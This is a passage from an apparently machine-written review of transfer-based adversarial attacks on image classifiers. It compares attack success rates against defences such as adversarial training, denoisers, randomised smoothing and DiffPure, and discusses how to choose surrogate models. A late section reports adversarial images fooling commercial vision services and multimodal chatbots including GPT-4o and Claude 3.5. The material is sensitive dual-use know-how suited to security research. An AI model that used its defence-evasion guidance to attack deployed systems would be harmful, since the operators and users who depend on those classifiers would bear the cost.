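In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when a label drawn at random from its own predictions was correct. For a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 2 to 3 points. However, the gain arose only because the gradients had become small and erratic. The network's weak spots remained, and adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained copy still transferred well.

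Adversarial training works better because it removes many of the vulnerabilities themselves. If AutoAttack has a low success rate against a model, transferred images should therefore have one too, and the best test of this supports it.

### Ordinary surrogates against robust models at 4/255

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran transfer attacks on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They generated the adversarial images on a WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, with standard training. They then tested the images on several models, including a standard ResNet-50 and nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

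The strongest of their transfer attacks on the ordinary victim was LGV. It trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate, which keeps the weights changing substantially, and saves eight versions per epoch. It then uses these 40 networks instead of one, so that the perturbation can't depend too closely on any single set of weights.

The table compares several attacks with AutoAttack, which has full access to the victim model. The Swin-L, a large vision transformer, was the top model on the ImageNet leaderboard at the time. Its training combined adversarial examples with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining.

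| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| DI | 71.31% | 2.20% | 0.85% |
| TI | 43.59% | 2.81% | 1.14% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.89% | 0.55% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 43.84% | 25.98% |

On the Swin-L, the best transfer attack scores 1.14, about 4% of the white-box reference of 25.98. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, LGV reaches about 7% of the reference. On an ordinary ResNet-50, which a white-box attack fools nearly every time, LGV reaches about 90%.

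These ratios would mean little if the success rates included clean errors. Djilani and colleagues define success as a change in the model's label, whatever the true label is. They report a robust accuracy of 59.56% for the Swin-L, so it misclassifies 40.44% of images under AutoAttack. The listed AutoAttack success rate is 25.98%, so it must exclude images that were misclassified before the attack. The transfer rates must exclude them too, because including them would imply a clean error of about 1%, which is unlikely for a model with that robust accuracy.

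Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. LGV's rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 2.92% in some tables and 1.33% in others, though the model seems to be the same. In the introduction, LGV's rate falls from 87.39% to 2.17%, but this compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a defended ResNet-18, a smaller network, and uses another surrogate. These inconsistencies don't affect the conclusion, since all of the rates on defended models are below 3%.

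### Why the transferred images fail

AutoAttack fooled the robust models on 26% to 44% of images, so adversarial examples for these models are not scarce. An attacker can also find them without the model's gradients. Square recolours randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the scores that the victim model returns. With at most 1,000 queries per image, it fooled the Swin-L on 8.65% of images and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 16.05%. These rates are a third of the white-box reference for the Swin-L and more than a third for the ResNet-50.

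Defended classifiers still have weaknesses, but attacks crafted on an ordinary surrogate target the wrong ones. Djilani and colleagues suggest that ordinary models share many weaknesses, which adversarial training removes. An attack on an ordinary surrogate targets these shared weaknesses because they are the easiest to exploit. Attacks crafted on robustly trained surrogates work better against defended classifiers but worse against ordinary ones.

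More computation doesn't help much. At 16/255, running LGV for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 15.16% to 16.39%. A larger perturbation budget helps more, but success stays low. On the Swin-L, TI's success rate rose from 1.14% at 4/255 to 2.43% at 8/255 and 6.84% at 16/255.

One model on the leaderboard was less resistant to transfer attacks than its rank suggests. It mixes the predictions of a robust Swin-L with those of an ordinarily trained convolutional network, with the aim of keeping the latter's accuracy. AutoAttack fools the mixture on 25.48% of images, slightly fewer than for the Swin-L alone, but DI fools it on 2.65%, about three times as many as for the Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional network, which they say shares the weaknesses of ordinary surrogates. White-box robustness predicts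 resistance to transfer well for most of their models, but evidently not for this kind of design.

### Defences that clean the image

Denoisers and purifiers try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, which they leave unchanged. When such a network is trained to restore the original pixels of adversarial images, the small errors it leaves can grow from layer to layer inside the classifier and still change the label.

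HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, addresses this by changing what the denoiser is trained to do. A network D estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, giving x̂ = x′ − D(x′). Training then minimises

| F(x̂) − F(x) |

where F stands for the classifier's features in one of its last layers and x is the original image. The cleaned image may differ a little from the original, as long as the classifier reacts to both in the same way. HGD won the defence track of the 2017 competition.

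This approach may fail against new attacks because D learns from examples of perturbations and may not subtract a different kind of pattern.

NRP, the neural representation purifier, is designed to avoid depending on particular attacks. Its training procedure creates perturbations that distort a fixed network's features as much as possible, without using labels, and the purifier learns to undo the distortion. Like HGD, it is a separate network that can be placed in front of many classifiers.

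### Defences that add noise

Randomised smoothing returns the most common label over many noisy copies of the image. With random noise η and a classifier f, the rule is:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c

Averaging over noise can't by itself remove the effect of a perturbation. For example, the toy classifier's score is linear, so noise raises it as often as it lowers it, and the most common label is the one the classifier would have given without noise. A transferred shift of 2ε would therefore fool the smoothed classifier exactly as often as the plain one. Smoothing helps mainly because f trains on noisy images, where the noise hides fine patterns, so it learns to rely on coarser ones.

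In return for the noise, the defender gets a proof. If each pixel value receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has probability p, no perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and length is the same total length as for the slightly robust surrogates. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, the guaranteed length is about 1.2. Changing every value by 16/255 produces a length of about 24, and even 4/255 produces about 6. The proof therefore promises nothing about the transfer attacks in these tests, and how well smoothing holds up against them is a matter for experiment.

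DiffPure combines noise with cleaning. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure proceeds as follows:

1. Scale the pixel values to run from −1 to 1.
2. Mix the image with random noise η to get √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · η, where a is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step until a clean picture remains.
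4. Classify that picture.

The noise should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model should then fill in what a natural image would contain. The perturbation remains if a is too close to 1, but if a is too small, the object itself disappears and the model may draw something else in its place.

A rough calculation suggests that perturbations are more likely to get through if they push many neighboring pixels in the same direction. With a = 0.8, the largest change that a budget of 16/255 allows is about 0.125 on the new scale, and the mixing shrinks it to 0.11. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, four times as much, so it hides a change to a single pixel. But if the perturbation pushes a whole patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the same direction, averaging over the 256 pixels shrinks the noise by a factor of 16, to about 0.03, and leaves the perturbation at 0.11. The perturbation is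 then four times as strong as the noise, so the diffusion model is likely to treat it as part of the picture.

### What gets through at 16/255

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes all five of these defences. The table shows untargeted success rates at 16/255. All the attacks use ResNet-50, or a model derived from it, as the surrogate. TIM is the benchmark's name for TI.

| Attack | Adversarially trained | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
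|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| L2T | 48.6% | 39.6% | 85.5% | 80.2% | 42.1% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 41.2% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

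HGD reduces the success of attacks from its own time but gives little protection against stronger ones. I-FGSM fools it on 5.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 17.9%, roughly a third and a half of their rates on the undefended Inception-v3. OPS fools HGD on 98.1% of images and Inception-v3 on 98.7%, and for LTP, L2T, MEF and DRA the rates on the two models are within about five percentage points of each other. One would expect this pattern if the denoiser had learned to recognise the traces of older attacks.

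NRP looks worse still, since even I-FGSM succeeds on 42.3% of images. The result probably depends on the classifier behind the purifier, which Wang and colleagues don't name in their description of the tests. An attack on four convolutional networks at once succeeds on 93.8% of images with NRP, but on no more than 67.5% with any other model outside those four. NRP may therefore be protecting one of those four networks or a very similar one.

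DiffPure is much harder to beat. LTP almost always fools the undefended convolutional networks but succeeds on only 26.0% of images with DiffPure. Comparing MI-FGSM with TIM suggests why. Unlike MI-FGSM, TIM blurs the gradient before each step, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Both attacks score 57.9% on the undefended VGG-16, but on DiffPure the blurring raises the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, which fits the idea that coarse patterns survive the noise. Coarse perturbations seem to have an advantage against defended classifiers more generally, since TI was the weakest of the five transfer attacks on Djilani and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 and the strongest on the robust Swin-L.

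OPS averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, with noise of up to three times the budget. A perturbation that works on all of those copies can withstand added noise, and DiffPure also starts by adding noise to the image. This could well be why OPS reaches 88.9% on DiffPure, by far the highest rate in the benchmark. Clean errors can explain little of it, since I-FGSM scores only 8.7%.

The columns for adversarial training and smoothing need more correction, because those models probably misclassify about 39% and 26% of clean images, respectively. Of the remaining images, OPS fools the adversarially trained model on roughly 36%, and DRA fools it on about 52%. For smoothing, the rates are roughly 59% for OPS and 81% for DRA. These rates are still high for images made without any knowledge of the defence.

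### How DRA retrains its surrogate

The distribution relevant attack (DRA) does best on the two defences where OPS is least effective. It changes the surrogate model and keeps the attack algorithm the same.

Ideally, an attacker would move an image to a region where real images of its class are extremely rare. Any classifier should be less reliable there, because its training data includes few such images. If p(x | y) measures how common an image x is among real images of class y, then ∇ₓ log p(x | y) is the direction that makes the image more typical of its class, and the attacker wants to move in the opposite direction. But an ordinary surrogate's gradient doesn't follow this direction, because it depends on that network's own predicted probability, including its quirks.

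DRA therefore fine-tunes the surrogate to bring the two directions together. If p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the surrogate gives to the true label, and s(x) = ∇ₓ log p_θ(y | x) is its gradient, the fine-tuning minimises

L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · ‖ s(x) − ∇ₓ log p(x | y) ‖²

The first term keeps the surrogate accurate, and λ sets how much the match between the gradients counts.

Nobody knows p(x | y), so the second term looks impossible to compute. A standard technique called score matching gets round this. Multiplying out the square gives one part that contains only s, one part that contains only the unknown gradient, and a product of the two. Fine-tuning can't change the part with only the unknown gradient, so it can be dropped. Integration by parts turns the average of the product into an average of derivatives of s. What remains to be minimised, averaged over real images, is

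‖ s(x) ‖² + 2 · ( the sum over i of ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ )

The first part is small when the surrogate's gradient is short at real images. The second is strongly negative when the probability of the true label falls away from a real image. Together they push the surrogate to place real images at peaks of that probability. The attacker then runs MI-FGSM on the retrained network, and each step lowers the probability from its peak.

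Adversarial training also tends to produce short gradients, since it makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. DRA's surrogate may therefore become mildly robust as a side effect, which could explain much of its success on the adversarially trained and smoothed models. The benchmark can't separate this effect from that of the better gradient direction.

Wang and colleagues also did not test DRA's surrogate together with OPS's transformations, because they left out combinations of attacks from different categories. Both attacks average about 82% over the five defences, and an attacker could use them together, since DRA changes the surrogate and OPS changes the inputs. Current methods could therefore probably beat the scores in the table at this budget. DRA may be less effective at smaller budgets, because it generally needed a large one in earlier comparisons.

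### A second look at DiffPure

Zhao and colleagues had already reported that DiffPure, which beat adversarial training in its original white-box tests, is vulnerable to transfer attacks. At 16/255, the generator attack CDA succeeded on 62.0% of images, and RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, succeeded on 69.4%. DiffPure's error on clean images was 8.3%, so the attacks caused most of these misclassifications.

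"Vulnerable" fairly describes those two cases, but not the whole set. Of the 25 attacks and variants they tried, 21 stayed below 30%. PGD scored 13.1%, not far above the clean error. GAPF, which fools undefended convolutional networks more than 99% of the time, reached only 28.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the defense's failures to perturbations with semantic content, meaning patterns that resemble parts of real objects. A diffusion model that fills in natural-looking detail may well preserve whatever makes classifiers label CDA's images as harps.

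The attacker may have had access to the target classifier in these tests. PGD images made on ResNet-50 succeeded 100% of the time against two simple preprocessing defences and 98.2% of the time against a third. Ordinary transfer doesn't reach such rates, so the classifier behind these defences was probably that same ResNet-50, and DiffPure may have been tested with it too. If so, the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, which makes PGD's failure against DiffPure more striking and the success of CDA and RFA slightly less impressive.

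Their results also show that a defence can work much better against some attacks than others. NRP let through 78.9% of PGD's images but only 3.9% of CDA's, although CDA is much stronger against undefended models. A newer defence, PubDef, trains a classifier directly on adversarial examples that transfer from public models. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.4%, far higher than with ordinary adversarial training, but GAPF fooled it on 99.3% of images. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a defence may largely overfit to attacks like those used to build it. The later benchmark doesn't reproduce the NRP figures, however, and CDA succeeds there on 70.8% of images.

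Adversarial training held up better in the same tests. CDA raised the main adversarially trained model's error rate from 22.2% on clean images to 26.0%, so it fooled the model on only about 5% of the images it had labelled correctly. RFA was the exception, raising the error rate to 62.0%.

Another adversarially trained model did much worse. Plain PGD had a 61.2% success rate against it, compared with a clean error of 23.0%, and all but two of the other attacks scored between 61% and 69%. Since such different attacks gave nearly the same result, the likely cause is a general sensitivity to perturbations of that size. The model came from the same 2020 study as the defended ResNets in Djilani and colleagues' tests, where attacks at 16/255 succeeded on far fewer images. That study released models trained for several perturbation budgets, so Zhao and colleagues may have used one trained for a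 smaller budget. Adversarially trained models vary widely in robustness, so a success rate on one is hard to interpret without knowing the budget it was trained for.

### Which defences hold, and at what budget

The two evaluations agree more closely than they seem to for the same attack at the same budget. At 16/255, MI-FGSM fools Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 11.24% of images and the Swin-L on 3.43%. The benchmark's 40.6% for MI-FGSM includes a clean error of 39%, so the attack fools the model on only 2% or 3% of the images it would otherwise label correctly. The older transfer attacks rarely work against adversarial training, even with a large budget.

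The newer attacks account for the rest of the difference. On the benchmark's model, replacing MI-FGSM with OPS or DRA raises the corrected success rate from about 2% to between 36% and 52%. On the Swin-L, quadrupling the budget raised TI's success rate only from 1.14% to 6.84%. The choice of attack therefore seems to matter more than the budget, although the victim models differ and the benchmark's was probably trained against perturbations of only 2/255.

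HGD and NRP clearly fail against attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Smoothing and DiffPure resist most attacks at that budget but fail against the best ones. Adversarial training with small perturbations gives partial protection. Attacks made on ordinary surrogates have so far caused few misclassifications in models with stronger adversarial training.

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, for which many of these defences were designed, adversarial training withstood every transfer attack that Djilani and colleagues made using an ordinary surrogate. The case for purification is weaker, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attack usually transferred between purifiers at that budget, though it needed a purifier as its surrogate.

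Neither evaluation tests OPS or DRA on the leaderboard's models, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap at 4/255 a better attack would close. The gap on the Swin-L is limited because AutoAttack, with full access to the model, fools it on 25.98% of images. A transfer attack that matched AutoAttack would still fail on about three images in four.

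## What the attacker needs to know about the victim

The transfer attacks that failed on robust classifiers at 4/255 all used an ordinary surrogate. An attacker who knows that the victim has a defence can pick a defended surrogate and will usually do better. A transfer attack doesn't need the victim's weights or outputs, but its success depends on how well the attacker guesses the victim's defence, design, training data and labels.

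### Matching the surrogate to the defence

Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101 as the surrogate and compared it with an ordinary network of the same design. One attack, GHOST, randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections (the links that carry data past a layer) so that each step attacks a slightly different network. On the robust Swin-L, GHOST's success rate rose from 0.53% with the ordinary surrogate to 8.16% with the adversarially trained one, or from 2% to about 31% of the white-box reference of 25.98%. The higher rate is close to the 8.65% that Square reached with up to 1,000 queries per image, although GHOST sends the victim no queries.

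BASES, which attacks several surrogates at once, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, nearly half of the reference. But BASES queries the victim, and its robust surrogates included a Swin-B, a smaller network with the same design and kind of defence as the victim, so the attacker's guess about the victim was fairly close.

A robust surrogate is a bad choice if the victim has no defence. Using one against an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the success rate by an average of 35.19 points across the attacks, with GHOST's rate falling from 49.36% to 17.95%. LGV lost only six points, but it also gained little on robust victims. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate reduces the surrogate's robustness before the attack begins.

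Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. The perturbation budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared undefended surrogates with three defended ones, which were the least robust, the median and the most robust of the leaderboard models they had collected. Their figures give the share of all images that the victim mislabels after the attack, including images it would have mislabeled anyway.

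Attacks from undefended surrogates caused an average error rate of 57.43% on undefended ImageNet victims, 25.05 points higher than attacks from the best defended surrogate. Defended surrogates did better against defended victims, though by a much smaller margin. Even the weakest of the three beat the undefended surrogates by 1.71 points on ImageNet and 4.61 points on CIFAR-10.

Those averages include two attacks that hardly work on defended ImageNet models, whatever the surrogate. Stronger attacks gain more from a defended surrogate. VNI-FGSM, a close relative of the variance-tuning attack VMI-FGSM, raised the error of defended ImageNet models by 1.67 percentage points with undefended surrogates and by 8.07 points with the median defended one. These models label about 72% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack fooled them on about 2% of those correctly labeled images with undefended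 surrogates and 11% with the defended one.

The attacker doesn't seem to need to know how strong the victim's defence is. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from barely robust to very robust, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples fooled other defended models. With only ten surrogates, they could have missed a moderate relation.

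The same tests give some evidence of how well OPS works at a small budget, since its highest scores all come from 16/255. At 4/255, OPS lowered the accuracy of 68 undefended ImageNet models from 75.78% to 32.04%, so it fooled them on about 58% of the images they had labelled correctly. The older Admix did slightly better, at about 62%. Both figures are well below the 90% or more that OPS reaches at the larger budget. On the 17 defended models, OPS was the best of the nine attacks from undefended surrogates but added only 3.67 percentage points of error. The ranking of the attacks is less certain than their general level of success, because Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates recommended in each attack's paper, where it named any, so the surrogates could differ between attacks.

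*The Scissors Effect* found that random resizing, which most current attacks apply by default, often harms transfer from robust surrogates. An attacker who switches to such a surrogate may therefore also need to turn off random resizing.

### Whether to hide a defence

The best surrogate depends on whether the victim has a defence, so the operator has a reason to keep that secret. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate and the operator chooses whether to use a defended model. The attacker wants to maximise the error rate, and the operator wants to minimise it. The table shows the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet.

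| | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce the choice should pick the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by using the undefended model 21.53% of the time, at random. The attacker's two options then give the same result:

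undefended surrogate: 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 ≈ 36.07

defended surrogate: 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 36.07

Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 points in this example, because the attacker can no longer be sure of matching the victim. Fenaux and colleagues found a benefit of 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of their 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

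Even these small gains depend heavily on the errors that models make on unaltered images. The undefended ImageNet models mislabel 24.22% of these images and the defended ones 28.34%. An attack from a defended surrogate adds more error to the undefended models (10.62 points) than to the defended ones (8.07 points), but the undefended models still make fewer errors in total because they started with fewer. If the payoffs counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended model would be the better choice against either surrogate, and secrecy would not help the defender. The same is true of six of the other ten combinations in which Fenaux and colleagues found a benefit.

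However, the game assumes an attacker who knows all four error rates and plays perfectly. Most research on transfer has used undefended surrogates, and an attacker who does the same causes an error rate of 30.01% on a defended model instead of 36.41%. Keeping the defence secret from such an attacker therefore lowers the error rate by 6.4 percentage points.

### When robust surrogates work on ordinary victims too

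Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, agree that robust surrogates work better against robust victims, but found that they also work better against ordinary victims. They adversarially trained 36 network designs that were also available in ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions.

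The attack was MIG, a momentum attack that replaces the plain gradient with one accumulated over increasingly bright versions of the image, starting from black. It was run on 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Images | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
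| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| From ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| From adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Against adversarially trained victims, attacks built on robust surrogates turned about 80% of the correct answers into wrong ones, compared with about 25% for attacks built on ordinary surrogates. Djilani et al. and Fenaux et al. found the same pattern, but much weaker. Against ordinary victims, the robust surrogates led by about six points, whereas in the other two studies they trailed by 25 to 35 points on average.

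The likely reason is that these surrogates were only mildly robust. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255, and one of their surrogates, a defended DenseNet-121, keeps only 13.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The defended ResNet-50 in Djilani and colleagues' tests keeps about 35% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks on ordinary convolutional networks also worked best from slightly robust surrogates. The attack budget of 16/255 may matter too, since the other two studies used 4/255 in their ImageNet comparisons. The studies also used different attacks and victims, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

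Awad and colleagues warn that adversarial training could make classifiers collectively less safe, because every published robust model is also a good surrogate. The warning is reasonable, and Djilani and colleagues make a similar point. But the 13.2% is weak evidence about strongly defended models, because the attack's budget was eight times the budget used in training.

Their detailed results also show that knowing the victim's model family can help an attacker choose a surrogate. For three of the four surrogate designs, the ordinary version worked better than the robust one against a larger ordinary model from the same family. Images from an ordinary DenseNet-121 left DenseNet-201 with 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for images from the robust version. For EfficientNet-B0 against B7, the figures were 14.35% and 22.90%. MobileNet was the exception. Images from an ordinary MobileNetV2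 left MobileNetV3-Large with 21.30% accuracy, compared with 11.05% for images from the robust version. An attacker who knows the family of an undefended victim is therefore often better off with an ordinary surrogate from that family, while one who has to guess may do better with a mildly robust surrogate, at least at this budget.

### Several surrogates and a few queries

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can also hedge by attacking several surrogates at once. Some ensemble attacks go further and use a few queries to find out which surrogates resemble the victim. They alternate between two steps:

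1. Attack all the surrogates together, giving each one its current weight.
2. Send that image to the victim and use its answer to adjust the weights.

This looks like an easy way to replace knowledge that the attacker lacks. Brau and colleagues built TransferBench to test it in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The surrogates resemble the victim in some settings and come from different families in others, while a third group of settings uses robust victims. They compared published attacks with simple baselines, including a plain average of the surrogates and methods that send no queries.

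The choice of surrogates mattered far more than the method. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates resembled the victim, but Brau and colleagues report that success dropped sharply when the surrogates came from other model families. Earlier papers may have made their methods look better than they were by using many surrogates (BASES used up to 20), because a larger pool is more likely to include a model similar to the victim.

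The queries helped very little. Adjusting the weights never beat the plain average, and an attacker who used the queries only to check whether an image had worked did better than one who used them to refine the attack. In every scenario, existing methods did worse than the baselines, and attacking robust victims remained an unsolved problem.

Djilani and colleagues' results for BASES fit this. With ordinary surrogates and a larger perturbation budget, doubling the number of queries raised its success rate on a defended ResNet-50 only from 13.76% to 14.05%. By contrast, replacing the surrogates with robust ones multiplied its success rate on the Swin-L by ten. Queries can still help an attacker who changes the image itself in response to each answer, as Square does, but this takes hundreds of queries.

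### Unknown training data and labels

In nearly all of these tests, the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same dataset. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) points out that an attacker in that position implicitly knows the victim's training data, input size and list of labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that add one fixed perturbation to every image, and concludes that knowing the victim's training data and number of classes inflates the transfer scores. The targeted attack TTAA, for example, scored much lower when its generator was trained on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs.

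Commercial recognition services are a good test because outsiders know neither their training data nor their models. They also use their own labels, which makes a successful attack harder to define. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Amazon's service, whose top three labels for a photograph of a baseball were "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order. All three are right, but a test that accepted only "baseball" in first place would record an error even without an attack.

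In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested altered images on Clarifai and judged its labels themselves. They first checked that Clarifai labeled the 100 original images correctly, then sent it 400 altered images, half of them targeted. Most of the untargeted images fooled it. Of the targeted images, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks together received labels unrelated to the true object. Most of the targeted images therefore worked as untargeted attacks, though few received a label close to the target. The changes to the images were larger than a budget of 16/255 would allow.

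The attacks looked less effective in the largest test of this kind. Mao and colleagues attacked the services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba with 36,000 images for object recognition, made from 200 photographs in 180 ways. They also limited the attacker's data by training each surrogate on about 500 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes, though some surrogates started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet. Transfer attacks performed poorly on average, although every kind they tried succeeded significantly more often than chance.

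Several patterns seen in laboratory tests did not hold on the services. Simpler surrogates weren't reliably better, and no surrogate design was best overall. FGSM and other single-step attacks beat iterated ones, and the total length of the perturbation predicted success better than the largest change to any pixel value. These two results may be connected, because an iterated attack often uses less of its budget than FGSM does. The study used mostly basic attacks, such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and none of the methods designed to improve transfer, such as momentum or resizing. Its results therefore probably understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

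Later papers with stronger attacks report much higher rates on Google Cloud Vision. The table shows results from three of them, all with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *StyLess* (2023) uses an untargeted attack. The targeted results come from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, and *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced M3D.

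| Attack | Images | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyLess | 1,000 | The service's top label changed | 85.2% |
| RAP | 500 | The target or a similar label was among the ten returned | 68.4% |
| M3D | 100 for each of five targets | The target or a similar label was among the ten returned | 23% to 61% |

The service's mistakes on unmodified images don't inflate the StyLess figure, because each altered image is compared with the service's own answer for the original. But a change from one correct label to another also counts. For example, a service might rank "sports" above "baseball" for the original image, and a small disturbance could be enough to swap them.

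The scoring rule for targeted attacks is lenient in a different way. M3D's best result, 61%, was for the target "bulldog", where "dog" also counted as a hit. About one ImageNet class in eight is a canine, so unless the test left out pictures of canines, some would have received the label "dog" without any attack. The 23% for "parachute", where no other label counted, is probably a better measure of M3D's success. The older attack TTP reached 25% for "bulldog" but only 4% for "parachute".

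RAP's 68.4% is also higher than the 47% that the newer Everywhere attack reached on the same service under a similar rule. The two tests used different images and targets, and Google can change its model at any time, so results from different years are hard to compare.

Small samples also make attacks hard to compare. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested attacks on Baidu's service, which can recognise more than 100,000 categories. It counted successes under a loose rule, which requires the true label to lose first place, and a strict rule, which requires it to drop out of the top five. The strict rule is a good idea because it doesn't count a swap between two correct labels as a success. But the test used 60 images, so a lead of 5 percentage points over the other attacks amounts to three images.

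### Models without a fixed list of labels

CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, has no list of labels of its own. Its operator writes the possible labels as text, and CLIP converts both the image and each label into a list of numbers. If E(x) is the list for the image and T(j) the list for label j, then

CLIP's answer = the label j with the largest cosine between E(x) and T(j)

The operator can rewrite the labels at any time, so an attacker can't aim at a known boundary between two of them. The attack has to move E(x) away from any text that describes the object, or towards some other meaning instead. In Springer and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples made with a robust surrogate caused CLIP to choose the attacker's label far more often than those made with an ordinary one.

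Recent attacks on CLIP use CLIP-like models as surrogates, so the attacker knows the type of victim. *DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to generate its attacks. When CLIP models classify images, it beats most earlier methods but only roughly matches X-Transfer, an attack from 2025. On models that write captions, its untargeted attack succeeds on about 19% of images from two standard datasets, slightly more than X-Transfer. These rates aren't comparable with those for classifiers, because a wrong caption is a different kind of failure from a wrong label.

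Multimodal chatbots can also name what is in a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists success rates from 2023 of 22% on Google's Bard, 26% on Bing, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. In a more recent test that is closer to classification, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used a ResNet-50 to make altered versions of 100 ImageNet-style pictures. It then asked three models to say yes or no to whether each image showed the true label, and separately to name the main object. The table gives the results for the strongest attack, which combined changes of perspective with DI and TI.

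| Model | Said that the image did not show the true label | Did not name the true label as the main object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 91% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 75% |

These rates are surprisingly high for images made on a single ordinary classifier, since the attacker used no knowledge of how the chatbots work or what they were trained on. But the results depended on how the question was asked. For at least 21 of the 100 images, Claude 3.5 failed to give the right name when the question was open but accepted the true label when the question offered it. Perhaps the hint helped it recognise a damaged picture. The open question may also have been too strict, because ImageNet has labels such as "Norwich terrier" and a chatbot may just answer "dog". If so, part of the 82% is error that would also occur on the unaltered images.

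The yes-or-no question has its own problem, because a model that always answered "no" would appear to be fooled every time. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used the same format to keep its experiments simple, and told the models to act as strict classifiers, which might encourage them to say "no". Asking the same questions about the unaltered pictures would show how much either problem matters.

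All three models in the table date from 2024. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) covers 24 multimodal models, ten of them commercial, and reports a higher average success rate than earlier attacks achieved, on both the commercial and the non-commercial models. It attributes the earlier attacks' weaker transfer to overfitting to the surrogate, caused by their reliance on its final layer. Feature-level attacks on ordinary classifiers are based on much the same explanation.

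## Whether transfer can be explained and predicted

Attack papers usually attribute failed transfers to overfitting to the surrogate, but that doesn't explain why an image made on one network ever fools another. Djilani and colleagues count at least ten theories of why this happens, and four of them have shaped most of the later work.

### Boundaries, gradients and shared directions

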